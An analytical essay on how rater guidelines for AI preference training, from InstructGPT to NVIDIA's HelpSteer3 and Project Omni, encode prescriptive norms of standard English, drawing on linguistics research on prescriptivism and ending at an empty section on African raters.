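# How rater guidelines set norms of English in AI preference data

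## Prescriptive grammar and the rater's job

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their writing style from paid workers called raters. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, following written instructions known as rater guidelines. Developers collect these choices and tune the model towards the kind of answer raters prefer. Raters are told to judge qualities such as helpfulness, but when they pick an answer they also pick its wording, including whether it says "utilize" or "use", and "it may be" or "it is". Over many thousands of choices, these preferences could create rules for English that nobody intended.

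Linguists have long studied the people who set rules for English, and the argument for counting rater guidelines among those rules starts from this research.

### Rules, standards and verbal hygiene

A descriptive rule describes a regularity in what speakers do, while a prescriptive rule sets out what they should say or write, according to established ideas of good and bad usage. *Fixing English* (Dovalil 2015) quotes both definitions from the linguist Anne Curzan's book of the same name, which it reviews. *Proper English Usage* (Ebner 2017) compares what three usage guides say about "literally". In 1942 Eric Partridge called the loose use of the word, as in "literally green with envy", a "slovenly colloquialism". In 1984 Bill Bryson told readers to leave the word out if they did not want to be taken literally. Of the three, only Pam Peters, in 2004, described usage, noting that writers had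 used the word loosely for most of two centuries and that the major dictionaries recognise the practice.

The word "prescriptive" has a bad reputation among linguists. In *Prescriptivism's umbrella*, Curzan (2014) traces the contrast between prescriptive and descriptive grammar back at least to Otto Jespersen, who in 1933 ranked descriptive grammar as more valuable. Curzan also observes that prescriptivism has served as the discipline's "bad guy". Strictly, "prescriptive" identifies a kind of rule, whether or not the rule is a good one.

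Prescriptive rules get much of their force from what linguists call standard language ideology, the belief that the standard form of a language is correct as a plain fact. Milroy (2007), in *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, compares standardizing a language with standardizing weights or electrical plugs. The aim is uniformity, so any form will do as long as there is only one. English could have settled on "I seen it", and Samuel Johnson's dictionary accepted both "soap" and "sope". Yet people who grow up with a standard language take "I saw it" to be simply correct, and many think it proper to discriminate, in hiring for example, against those who speak otherwise. Rosina Lippi-Green calls this belief the "myth of the standard language", a phrase that Ugwuanyi (2026) applies to AI in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. Curzan, Queen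 and colleagues (2023), in *Language Standardization & Linguistic Subordination*, add that speakers of all varieties tend to accept the belief, including people whose own English is faulty by that standard.

A standard language needs people to maintain it. James and Lesley Milroy, as Ebner reports, divided standardization into seven stages. The last two are codification, the work of dictionaries and grammars, and prescription, the work of usage guides. France has an academy to maintain its standard. Jonathan Swift proposed one for English in 1712, but it was never founded. In the United States, Curzan and colleagues find only "a loose network of language authorities", including editors, teachers and dictionary writers. In Milroy's account, people in a culture with a standard language assume that the language belongs to a few people with authority over it, who are "usually not clearly specified".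 A company that instructs raters could become part of this network of authorities without anyone announcing it.

Much of what raters decide is better described as "verbal hygiene" than as grammar in the strict sense. Deborah Cameron coined the term for all the ways people try to clean up language to fit their ideals. Her definition, quoted by Watanabe (2013) in *Verbal Hygiene*, lists beauty, truth, efficiency, logic, correctness and civility. Plain-language campaigns and newspaper style guides are both examples. Wegner (2000), in *Verbal Hygiene*, a review of the first edition of Cameron's book, recounts her study of copy editors, whom she called "all but invisible". Cameron described the style guide of the London *Times* as an accumulation of personal quirks that became rules, until no one could remember the reasons for them. She advised linguists to ask "who prescribes for whom, what they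 prescribe, how, and for what purposes".

Curzan sorts prescriptivism by its aims, as Ebner explains. Standardizing rules enforce the standard variety, for instance by ruling out double negatives. Stylistic rules choose between forms that are both standard, such as "To whom did you speak?" and "Whom did you speak to?" Restorative rules revive older usage, as when some Americans insist that food is "healthful", never "healthy". Politically responsive rules promote inclusive wording, as in reforms of sexist language. Stylistic prescriptivism grew a great deal in the last century. Chapman (2024), in *Good Writing and Good English*, finds that usage guides condemned clichés, pompous words and whole fields such as journalism and business writing for poor taste rather than incorrect English. Stylistic rules also matter in rating, because when both of a chatbot's answers are in standard English,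 any preference between their wordings is stylistic.

Software has prescribed rules of English before. Curzan (2014), in *Checking grammar and grammar checkers*, begins with a sentence in which Microsoft Word underlined a "which" clause in green and suggested "that". Writers could accept the suggestion, click "ignore" or turn the checker off, but it was on by default, and many did not know how to turn it off or lacked the confidence to overrule it. Word had hundreds of millions of copies in circulation, against a few million for a best-selling usage guide, and Curzan judged its checker arguably the most powerful prescriptive force in the world at the time. The checker's advice looked neutral because it bore no author's name. Curzan asked whether computational linguists, educational linguists or English teachers were writing the rules. There was less evidence of how the checker affected people's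 prose, and Dovalil records her admission that its influence still needed proper study.

A chatbot has similar reach and anonymity to a grammar checker, but it uses its preferred English without anything like the green line that showed writers a rule was being applied. However, a user who dislikes the style can ask the chatbot for another.

### One answer in three registers

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to eat cooked rice after a night on the kitchen counter. Here is one reply in three registers, a register being the variety of language that suits a situation:

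- For a food-safety leaflet: "Consumption of rice left at room temperature overnight is inadvisable, as harmful bacteria may have multiplied."
- For a colleague: "It's best not to eat it, because bacteria may have grown in it overnight."
- For a friend: "Nah, bin it. That rice will make you ill."

The replies become less formal down the list, but hedging is separate from formality. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, like "may" in the first two replies. The friend could hedge too ("I'd probably bin it, it might make you ill") without sounding more formal. Hedges also show how certain the speaker is. The rice might do no harm, so the friend overstates the risk by saying "will", and a rater could fairly mark the reply down for that. Marking it down for "nah" would penalize informality instead.

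All three replies are in standard English, including the casual one. Ebner summarises the linguist Peter Trudgill's argument that Standard English is neither a style nor a register, because people can be informal in it and can discuss any topic in a nonstandard dialect. "Don't eat no rice what's been out all night" gives the same advice in a different dialect. Guidelines could therefore push a model towards formality without changing its dialect, or the reverse.

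### From raters to a tuned model

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In the classic procedure, raters then write demonstrations, which are full answers to sample questions, and developers train the model to imitate them. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, says that early projects relied heavily on these carefully written answers, whereas people now more often supply questions or work on very hard tasks. When a model imitates a demonstration, it also learns from the writer's English, including the spelling.

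Next, the model produces two answers and a rater compares them on a scale, often with five points from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which does not allow a tie. Developers commonly reduce the result to one chosen and one rejected answer, and a collection of such pairs is called preference data. The rater judged the chosen answer better than the other, but not necessarily good. Many developers buy this work from specialist vendors and agree with them on long, detailed instructions. In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with the first weeks spent partly on calibration.

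From these pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a score for how much raters would like it. In the usual set-up, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point raises an answer's chance to about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. It doesn't use the raters' reasons, so if raters tend to choose the more formal of two otherwise equal answers, formality raises an answer's score in the same way accuracy does.

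In the last step, preference training, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A slight preference in the data can grow at this stage. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs. The model still picks up the norms in the data when it is trained this way.

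Some of the comparing is now done by AI judges, which are language models that read the two answers and pick a winner by following a written prompt. Lambert reports that many teams new to the method skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models, and he expects AI to take a larger share. The balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public. Someone still writes the AI judge's instructions, but where they don't cover a case, the judge relies on preferences it learned in training.

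### Where a norm of English can enter

The openings are the written rule, the choice of raters, the raters' own taste and the model's earlier training.

A guideline can contain explicit rules about language, or it can ask vaguely for quality, which raters then interpret as they were taught in school. Ugwuanyi argues that developers typically tell raters to prioritize correctness, accuracy and consistency, and that this promotes standard English. Ugwuanyi also argues that raters come to absorb the system's standard of good language, even where it devalues their own. The argument is plausible, but Ugwuanyi quotes no guideline to support it, and "accuracy" may only mean getting the facts right, so the claim needs to be checked against the guidelines themselves.

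The choice of raters matters even when the guidelines don't mention language. Coyne lists the decisions involved, including what qualifications to require and whether to drop a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. Developers may also compare raters' answers with their own labels or with other raters' answers. These checks can make a rater with a different sense of what sounds right in English look careless. If a majority vote then decides each pair, the final label leaves out the minority's preference.

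Raters' own tastes can also reach the model without any written rule. Lambert describes biases, such as a liking for flattery, that often fall outside any criteria a developer would think to give raters. Raters also respond to length, formatting and, disproportionately, how an answer begins.

The base model leans toward standard English before raters see any of its answers. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) connects this to the history of standardization, in which mass schooling and literacy spread the standard language and so produced text uniform enough for a model to learn its statistics. Developers then narrow that text further. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) notes that when they clean web pages with lists of banned words, they remove nonstandard English disproportionately. This limits raters' choices, because developers prefer comparisons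 between answers from the model they are training, and raters cannot choose a phrasing that the model never offers. A chatbot's formal, standard English is therefore weak evidence about raters on its own. Stronger evidence has to come from the guidelines, the recorded choices, or a comparison of the same model before and after tuning.

The argument over "delve" shows how hard it is to tell these routes apart. In 2024 Alex Hern of *The Guardian* attributed ChatGPT's frequent use of the word to its African raters, since "delve" is common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and found that "delve into" appeared roughly 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023, as people took up AI writing tools. Rates were highest in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and lower in Nigeria and Ghana. News is not business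 correspondence, so the count does not refute Hern outright, but it leaves his popular explanation with little support.

### Hidden rules and the case for having them

Users do not normally see the rules that raters follow. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and says that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Some companies publish their guidelines, but a chatbot's answers do not refer users to them.

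Preference data can also record a judgment about language as a judgment about helpfulness. If a rater prefers the leaflet's reply about rice to the friend's because it sounds more professional, the record will show that it won on helpfulness. Some rating screens have room for notes, but the reward model typically learns only from which reply won, so anyone who later wants to know how much formality mattered has to estimate it statistically. The reasons for the rules at Cameron's newspaper were forgotten over the years, but in preference data the reasons may never have been written down, even if no one meant to hide them.

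It may also be harmless, or even what people want. A chatbot has to answer in some wording, and no wording is neutral. Watanabe reports that Cameron herself considers verbal hygiene neither right nor wrong, and impossible to eliminate. According to Wegner, Cameron thinks the useful question in such debates is which norms are most desirable. Milroy criticizes the ideology but grants that a standard variety is far more widely understood than a local dialect and is useful for the same reasons as standard weights. A service with users in many countries seems to have a clear reason to use one. Speakers of other varieties also don't necessarily want a machine to talk as they do. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to those that used AAL.

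One reply is that people learn to prefer the standard from the same schools and institutions that devalue the alternatives. That is probably true, but people still hold the preference, and a developer who overrode it would be prescribing too. A better reply is that the argument from usefulness supports some norms much more than others. It supports a single spelling of "soap" and a widely understood dialect, but gives much less support to preferring "inadvisable" over "best not to", since most readers understand both. Raters have the most discretion in choices of that second kind.

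## What the published guidelines say about language

Most published rater guidelines focus on facts, safety and following the user's request, and give only a few lines to English. Some of those lines state a rule, such as using American spelling. Some use language only to break ties between otherwise equally good answers. Others give a sample sentence, or name someone the chatbot should sound like, and leave raters to infer the style. The guidelines leave out many questions of language, which raters settle as they see fit.

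Stated rules, such as "use American English," are the easiest to dispute because they make the developer's choice explicit. A sample sentence can convey an equally strong preference without stating it, so no one has to defend it.

### Stated rules

The best-known early instructions are OpenAI's for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI told raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Its examples of helpfulness included writing in "clear language", not rambling and not repeating the question. They also included sensitivity to international readers, for whom "football" may not mean American football and "the president" may not mean the president of the United States. This guidance covers differences in what words mean between countries, but not differences in spelling or grammar. Another example was answering the question a user meant to ask,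 even if the user had "mis-asked it", which should help people who find written English hard.

OpenAI revised its instructions to raters during the project, and the published version comes from the final evaluation, when raters judged finished models. In that version, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outranked helpfulness, but helpfulness came first when raters labelled the training data earlier. If OpenAI already counted clear, concise writing as part of helpfulness then, that kind of writing counted for more in the training data than the published ranking suggests.

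The chip maker NVIDIA has released much fuller guidelines. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons and includes the instructions given to raters. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. They then recorded which answer was better and by how much.

Most of the rules about English come under clarity. Raters could tick boxes for "awkward phrasing" and "style changes", and the description of a middling score lists run-on sentences alongside contradictions and blatant repetition. A run-on sentence joins clauses without the punctuation that teachers expect, as in "The shop's shut, try tomorrow." Long run-ons can be hard to follow, but that one is easy to understand, so the rule partly counts breaking a convention of school writing as a lack of clarity.

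The box for style changes is vaguer. Raters compared the answer with the earlier turns of the conversation, both the user's and the chatbot's, and decided for themselves which changes were "unwarranted". A casual answer after several formal ones could lose points, and so could a stiff reply to a chatty user.

People who write demonstrations can face stricter rules than people who compare answers. Meta reports in *Llama 2* (2023), a paper on its own models, that reviewers approved only written answers free of "grammatical, spelling and other writing errors". The reviewers could also edit an answer to improve its "structure, cohesiveness and style", as Cameron's invisible copy editors do. Candidates for the job took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and needed 90 per cent on the first part to continue. In another test they graded and ranked sample answers,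 and had to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. That test could pass on the team's taste in English even where no written rule described it.

*Writing great instructions*, advice from Mercor, a company that recruits raters for AI developers, includes a sample guide for people who write demonstrations, which is the closest thing to a newspaper style guide. The tone should be "polite, professional, neither too formal nor too casual", and writers should use American English. They should also avoid "I" and "we" unless told otherwise. In the accompanying marking scheme, spelling "color" as "colour" and omitting the Oxford comma (the comma before "and" in a list) are minor errors.

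A publisher has good reason to keep to one spelling, but the marking scheme counts "colour" as an error when the writer has only failed to follow the customer's choice. This is the slide Milroy describes, from treating a form as uniform to treating it as correct, within one project. Mercor does present the guide as a template for customers to adapt, and openly says that the "model's output does pick up the stylistic preferences people introduce" when they rank or write answers.

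Language counts for even more in *Project Omni*, a set of undated instructions for comparing replies from chatbots that play characters. The instructions don't name a company. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) cites a Business Insider report that Meta was working with Alignerr, a data-labelling firm, on an initiative called "Project Omni", but only the shared name links the instructions to that initiative.

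Raters on the project score each reply from 1 to 3 on grammar, presentation, consistency of language and fluency. A reply that gets a 1 on any of these "cannot be preferred", however good its content. Grammar mistakes lead to a 1 only if they make the reply hard to understand, and a reply whose meaning is still clear gets a 2. Raters make an exception for characters whose instructions call for slang or ungrammatical speech.

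*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also ranks language first. Four computer science students rated answers on fluency, relevance and substance, in that order of importance. Fluent language had to be natural and "free from grammatical errors or gibberish", which puts "he don't" in the same category as nonsense. The researchers used these ratings only to evaluate their method, so the ratings would not have directly trained a chatbot.

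### Rules for breaking ties

OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". This sets a register, though the instruction doesn't mention one. Of the replies about leftover rice, the colleague's fits best, because the leaflet's is too stiff for a customer assistant and the friend's "Nah, bin it" is too familiar.

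Raters also tagged answers as "Inappropriate for customer assistant". OpenAI used this tag as one of several proxies for harm, alongside tags for violent content and harmful advice, so an accurate answer full of swearing could be counted as harmful. But not every user wants a customer assistant. OpenAI's sample requests include a chatbot called Marv that answers reluctantly and sarcastically, and a rater judging Marv's answers would have had to decide whether to prioritize the user's wishes or the standard for a customer assistant.

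Wang and colleagues set out their tie-breaks in more detail. Raters ranked answers by overall helpfulness, then correctness, clarity, length, and complexity. They could normally consider length or complexity only when the answers were equal on every higher criterion. Small grammatical errors and typos counted under clarity. Raters could use them to separate two answers that seemed equal, but otherwise had to ignore them unless they made an answer much harder to read. This is lenient by the standards of usage guides.

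Suppose a user asks, "Why did my bread go stale so fast in the fridge?" and the rater sees two answers:

- Answer A: "Cold makes the starch in bread harden faster. Freezing stops that, so freeze any slices you aren't eating soon."
- Answer B: "Cold make the starch in bread harden faster. Freezing stop that, so freeze any slices you ain't eating soon."

Answer B leaves the "-s" off "makes" and "stops", as speakers of several dialects do, including African American Language. It also uses "ain't". Both answers give the same advice, so both earn 5 for correctness. An answer's clarity score drops to 4 if its wording is confusing in one or two places. Nothing in B is confusing, so it should also earn 5 for clarity. But a rater who finds "cold make" awkward can tick the box for awkward phrasing, take a point off B for clarity, and lower its helpfulness score as a result. Answer A then wins without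 a tie-break, and B's dialect is recorded as a lack of clarity.

A more tolerant rater gives both answers full marks. In that case, the guidelines allow the rater to choose A for its grammar but do not require it. A rater who reads B as dialect without errors has no grammatical reason to prefer A, and so compares length. The guidelines are not quite consistent about length. One passage calls a preference based on length "acceptable" in a tie, while under another, raters "should slightly prefer the shorter one". Both answers have 19 words, so the rater has to use personal judgement.

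Three to five raters judge each pair, on a scale where a slight preference for A counts as −1 and a slight preference for B as +1. Wang and colleagues average the three scores that agree most and round the result. If three of five raters slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, the average leaves out the two scores for B, and the overall score is −1. If only three raters judge the pair and they split two to one for A, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues leave such ties out of reward model training.

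So three of five raters can turn an optional tie-break into a training example. Since A and B differ only in grammar, a reward model can learn only about grammar from them. Placing grammar low on the list of priorities does not prevent this, because grammar still decides between answers that are otherwise equal. Such pairs are probably rare, because the two answers always came from different language models, which seldom give the same advice in nearly the same words.

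The same pair would fare differently elsewhere:

| Guidelines | What applies to the bread answers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's final evaluation | In borderline cases, raters imagine a customer assistant | A wins if the rater expects such a person to use standard grammar |
| *Llama 2*, written answers | Reviewers approve only error-free text, and may fix small mistakes | A reviewer edits B until it reads like A |
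| Mercor, sample marking scheme | Reviewers mark grammatical errors as minor or major | B loses marks for language |
| *Project Omni* | A grammar score of 1 rules an answer out | B gets a 2, because it is easy to understand, and escapes the veto, but A still looks better |
| *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* | Fluency, including grammar, matters most | B scores lower on the most important factor |

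None of these rules favours B, and the NVIDIA guidelines come closest to treating the two answers as equals.

### Norms in examples and comparisons

A sample answer often shows raters or writers what a developer likes more vividly than a rule does, but it can also contradict the rule. Mercor asks in its sample instructions for responses that "mimic natural human conversation". In its style guide's example of a bad exchange, someone types "photosynthesis?" and the reply is "it's how plants make food from sunlight." In the good example, the reply to a full question is a textbook definition that mentions chlorophyll, carbon dioxide and glucose.

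The bad reply is correct and closer to what a person would say. It differs from the good one in length, detail, capitalization and register, so a writer can't tell which of these is the fault, and the safest course is to imitate the good reply's textbook style in every respect. The examples for American English don't help either, because Mercor's good and bad answers are identical, presumably by mistake.

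The sample sentences in *Project Omni* conflict more sharply with its rules. Its worst example of English grammar begins "me n my pal gotoe teh stoe n buyde sumfin". Some of this is mistyping, like "teh" for "the". But "sumfin", like "thang" and "eva" later in the passage, is a spelling that novelists and cartoonists use to suggest dialect or working-class speech. The notes mark "sumfin" as unclear. The corrected version also makes two changes that don't make the story easier to understand. It changes "me n my pal" to "My pal and I", although many people who speak standard English say "me and my pal", and it later replaces "pal" with "friend".

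The best example of English fluency is a sentence about machine learning, in which "it's essential to consider the paradigmatic shift towards explainable AI". The notes praise its "clear and intelligent vocabulary" and its "natural and human-like tone". Yet the rules define poor fluency as language that sounds "overly formal, robotic, and/or templated", or that uses more jargon than the user did. The example comes with no user message, so raters cannot check whether it uses more jargon than the user. Raters who studied the examples would learn that good English sounds like academic writing, though they might well mark this sentence down if they had read only the rules.

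The same instructions give more guidance on dialect for Spanish than for English. In one example, a user greets the chatbot in Colombian slang, and the chatbot replies in very formal Spanish, with a word for "you" that does not match the user's. The reply gets the lowest score for consistency. The instructions also remind raters that Spanish varies by region. For English, they allow slang when it suits a character, and mixtures such as Hinglish (Hindi and English) and Spanglish, but they include no matching reminder about regional dialects. The rule that a reply should use the type of language found in the prompt could justify answering a Glaswegian in Scots, but the English examples do not encourage this.

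Comparisons can also rank whole languages. When an answer came in the wrong language, Wang and colleagues had raters deduct points according to the effect on the user. For a question in Chinese, a reply in English lost 2 points and a reply in Japanese lost 4, which would reduce a perfect clarity score to 3 or 1. They explained that "it is reasonable to assume the user is fluent in English". English is probably more useful than Japanese to most people who write in Chinese, but fluency is a lot to assume about users who chose to write in Chinese. Chinese was the largest language in the multilingual part of the dataset, with 30.2 per cent of the samples.

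The NVIDIA scale for complexity runs from language that "children under 6" can understand, through levels matched to stages of schooling, to language that takes a postgraduate education. The top level covers both technical terms and "elevated language", and cites lawyers, scientists, engineers and doctors. A scale based on schooling makes both kinds of language look like signs of education, although "myocardial infarction" requires medical knowledge and "inadvisable" requires only a preference for formal words.

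The scale describes answers without treating complex ones as better, and the guidelines tell raters to ignore complexity when ranking unless the answers are otherwise tied. An answer far too technical for its reader loses marks for clarity instead. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes similar scales for a dataset that volunteers wrote and rated. Volunteers rated messages from serious to humorous and from ordinary to creative, with no hint that either end was better. The scale from rude to polite was less neutral, and its example of politeness was using words like "please".

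### Silences

Some instructions barely mention language. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, Lambert (2023) told raters to choose "whatever answer you personally find more useful". His text derives partly from InstructGPT's but omits the lines on clear language, international readers and the customer assistant. Raters watched for answers that broke off mid-word, promised to do a task but never did it, or drifted into an invented conversation. They otherwise judged wording by their own taste.

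A developer who writes no rules about language has the advantage of not imposing a standard, but the raters' own English then becomes the standard. Each rater would judge the two answers about bread by the English they already favor, and the instructions would give them no reason to do otherwise.

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample for people who rank answers, contains almost as little about language. Raters must put helpfulness first, then accuracy, then harmlessness, and the guidelines include nothing on the grammar or tone of the answers. But they require raters who write their own questions to use "correct spelling and grammar". Such data would contain few questions in nonstandard English, so a model trained on it would learn little about which replies suit the people who ask them.

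Guidelines can also leave taste open deliberately. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared long research reports written by AI. The researchers trained them to interpret the criteria the same way, but stated that they did not want to enforce "a single 'correct' aesthetic preference". Before reading the reports, each rater noted the audience or tone that the user seemed to want, which tied their judgement of register to the request. Raters could not call a tie, so when two reports served the user equally well, they probably chose by taste.

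Wang and colleagues' guidelines refer to grammatical errors without defining them or naming a variety of English, although more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. A rater could reasonably mark "colour", "I've got" or "he don't" as an error or accept it. For computer code, raters checked whether answers followed established coding styles. The paper cites Google's published style guide for Python but no equivalent for English.

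Rules can also disappear when an AI judge replaces human raters. Wang and colleagues trained AI judges on the raters' scores and wrote a shorter prompt for them. The prompt covers accuracy, clarity, relevance and detail, and calls for scoring "as strict as possible", but it omits the instruction to ignore small grammatical errors. A judge could still learn that leniency, since training penalizes any gap between its scores and the raters' scores, but only if the raters had been lenient themselves.

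### Instructions and raters' choices

Guidelines record what developers asked for, but raters may have done something else. Some evidence of what they did comes from the short explanations that Wang and colleagues collected with each choice, though these had their own rules. Raters wrote one or two complete sentences in English, with no lists, grammatical errors or first-person phrases such as "I think that". They opened with a set phrase such as "Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2". This kept the data uniform but also disguised personal taste, because the guidelines allow a "subjective preference" for simpler or more complex wording when two answers are otherwise tied, and a rater who acted on one had to report it as a fact about the answers.

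When Wang and colleagues searched the explanations for keywords, 49.5 per cent contained a word linked to coherence and 49.4 per cent a word linked to correctness, although the guidelines put correctness first. Words about length appeared in 31.2 per cent, although length should normally have mattered only in ties. These counts are crude because the keywords for coherence include "relevant", "direct" and "list", and those for length include "detailed" and "thorough", which a rater might well use to praise a complete answer. No keyword concerns grammar or formality, so the counts don't measure how often either one decided a choice.

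The companies that manage raters may also influence them. Scale AI supplied the raters for the general, science and coding questions, and another company, Translated, supplied those for other languages. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer "better", whereas Translated's tended to prefer one only slightly, and their combined scores peaked near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, "explicitly or implicitly", to judge more firmly. The multilingual questions may also have been easier, which would have made the answers closer in quality.

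At least some raters work closely from the guidelines. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces a newspaper report in which a woman who had worked on Google's Gemini described choosing the response that "aligned best with the guidelines" and then rating it by its violations. Another worker said that tightening constraints made her question the quality of her work. A rater in a hurry can spot "ain't" at a glance but has to run a search to check a claim about starch, so haste may give language more influence than it is meant to have.

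Even careful raters may fail to judge content separately from wording. *Human feedback is not gold standard* found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors people perceived in an answer, so ranking accuracy above style does not keep style out of the result. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated which words raters looked at before choosing. One rater, comparing answers to a question about flavouring beef patties, lingered on an odd remark that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and chose the answer that contained it. The recorded choice does not show whether the remark amused the rater or merely failed to put them off.

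Raters also receive instructions that never appear in published guidelines. Mercor urges customers to log every clarification and number each version of their instructions, and warns against leaving changes in a Slack channel, where newcomers struggle to catch up. Vendors can add rules too. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* relays a Business Insider report about a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose workers helped to tune Anthropic's models. The spreadsheet allowed workers to use sources such as Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and ruled out others, including *The New York Times* and Reddit. The report doesn't suggest that language was the reason, but a ban on Reddit would have steered workers away from one of the largest collections of casual English on the web. Anthropic said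 it had not known about the spreadsheet.

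## Who the raters are

Rater guidelines leave many questions of English to the raters' judgement, so it matters who the raters are and where they learned to write. Developers rarely publish this information. Most of the evidence comes from one small survey at OpenAI and from open datasets whose makers describe the people they hired. There is even less evidence for the popular theory that chatbots get their style from African raters.

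### OpenAI's contractors

About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT. OpenAI found them through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and 19 of them later answered its voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these respondents, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. About three-quarters were under 35, and 89 per cent had a university degree.

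Those percentages are consistent with 18 answers to the nationality question, so 22 per cent would be four people and 17 per cent three. One person was Zimbabwean, the only African nationality listed. Answers from the 20 or so contractors who did not reply could change these figures completely. OpenAI also did not ask about first language, so a Filipino respondent might have spoken English at home since childhood or used it only for study and work.

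OpenAI's selection process is better evidence of its contractors' taste. Candidates ranked answers to the same request and flagged offensive or otherwise sensitive text, and OpenAI compared their rankings and flags with its researchers' own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, and the researchers marked these answers out of 7. OpenAI looked for about 75 per cent agreement and a writing score of 6, but it treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice subjectively.

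A test like this can select for taste in English before a rater reads the guidelines. Suppose it has 20 comparisons, and in six of them the answers differ only in register, like the colleague's and the friend's replies about leftover rice. The researchers always prefer the colleague's style. A candidate who prefers the friend's style but matches the researchers on all 14 questions of substance agrees with them 70 per cent of the time and fails. Another candidate who shares their taste but makes three mistakes of substance agrees with them 85 per cent of the time and passes.

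How often this happened depends on how many comparisons raters decided by wording, a number OpenAI has not published. OpenAI screened raters mainly to find people who noticed sensitive content. It also asked raters who had not taken the screening test to judge the finished models, and they preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened raters did. But GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, so the two groups could agree that InstructGPT was better and still disagree about wording such as "nah".

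### Raters in open datasets

Wang and colleagues give a much fuller account of the 6,400 or so people who rated answers for NVIDIA's dataset. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. The general questions had a lower bar. About 89 per cent of the raters who judged those were in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. The other groups looked very different, as these percentages from Wang and colleagues show:

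| Raters' location | General questions | Code | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3 | 25.3 | 5.6 |
| Canada | 10.8 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| India | 2.8 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| Egypt | under 0.05 | 15.4 | none |
| Kenya | none | none | 0.6 |
| Nigeria | none | none | 0.6 |

Nearly all the Egyptian raters judged code. If their choices differed from the Americans', the reason could be their nationality or the subject matter, since a good explanation of code differs from a good explanation of an everyday topic. Anyone who compares raters by country in data like this has to separate the two. Location is also only a rough guide to which English a rater learned, since someone in Texas may have learned it in Manila.

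The published choices also make raters look more alike than they were. Wang and colleagues discarded outlying scores and dropped any pair of answers on which even the three closest scores differed by more than two points, reasoning that the question was too subjective or that raters had missed something. The remaining scores agree very closely, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They credit this partly to strict recruitment and to the filtering itself. A rater who judged English differently from the others could therefore meet every entry requirement and still have little effect on the data.

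In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to keep such disagreements. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies. Participants chose their own topics, talked to several of 21 models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately didn't define a good answer, so the ratings reflect personal taste more than those of professional raters working from a manual do.

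Kirk and colleagues matched participants in Britain and the United States to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller studies elsewhere, each in one country. They acknowledge that the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. They recorded participants' proficiency in English and their countries of birth and residence, but not which variety of English they spoke, so the data would not distinguish a Glaswegian who grew up speaking Scots from one who did not.

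Newer collections include more data from outside the West and in languages other than English. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for its Western slant and offers about 18,000 rows of data each from India and Brazil. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Both projects are mainly about values, such as how views on religion or family differ between countries. They could help a developer who wants raters to resemble the public, but they were not designed to test whether Brazilians and Indians like the same register of English.

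Commercial recruiters sometimes hire openly for skill in English. In an investigation for Africa Uncensored, Arends and Cleary examined more than 5,770 job advertisements from Mindrift, a company that recruits freelance "AI tutors". Applicants normally had to state their level of language proficiency, and the job titles included "Freelance English Editor – AI Tutor" and "Freelance English Proofreader – AI Tutor". Editors and proofreaders are paid to notice departures from standard written English. The advertisements do not show how many people Mindrift hired, and they shared only 238 titles.

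### The argument over African raters

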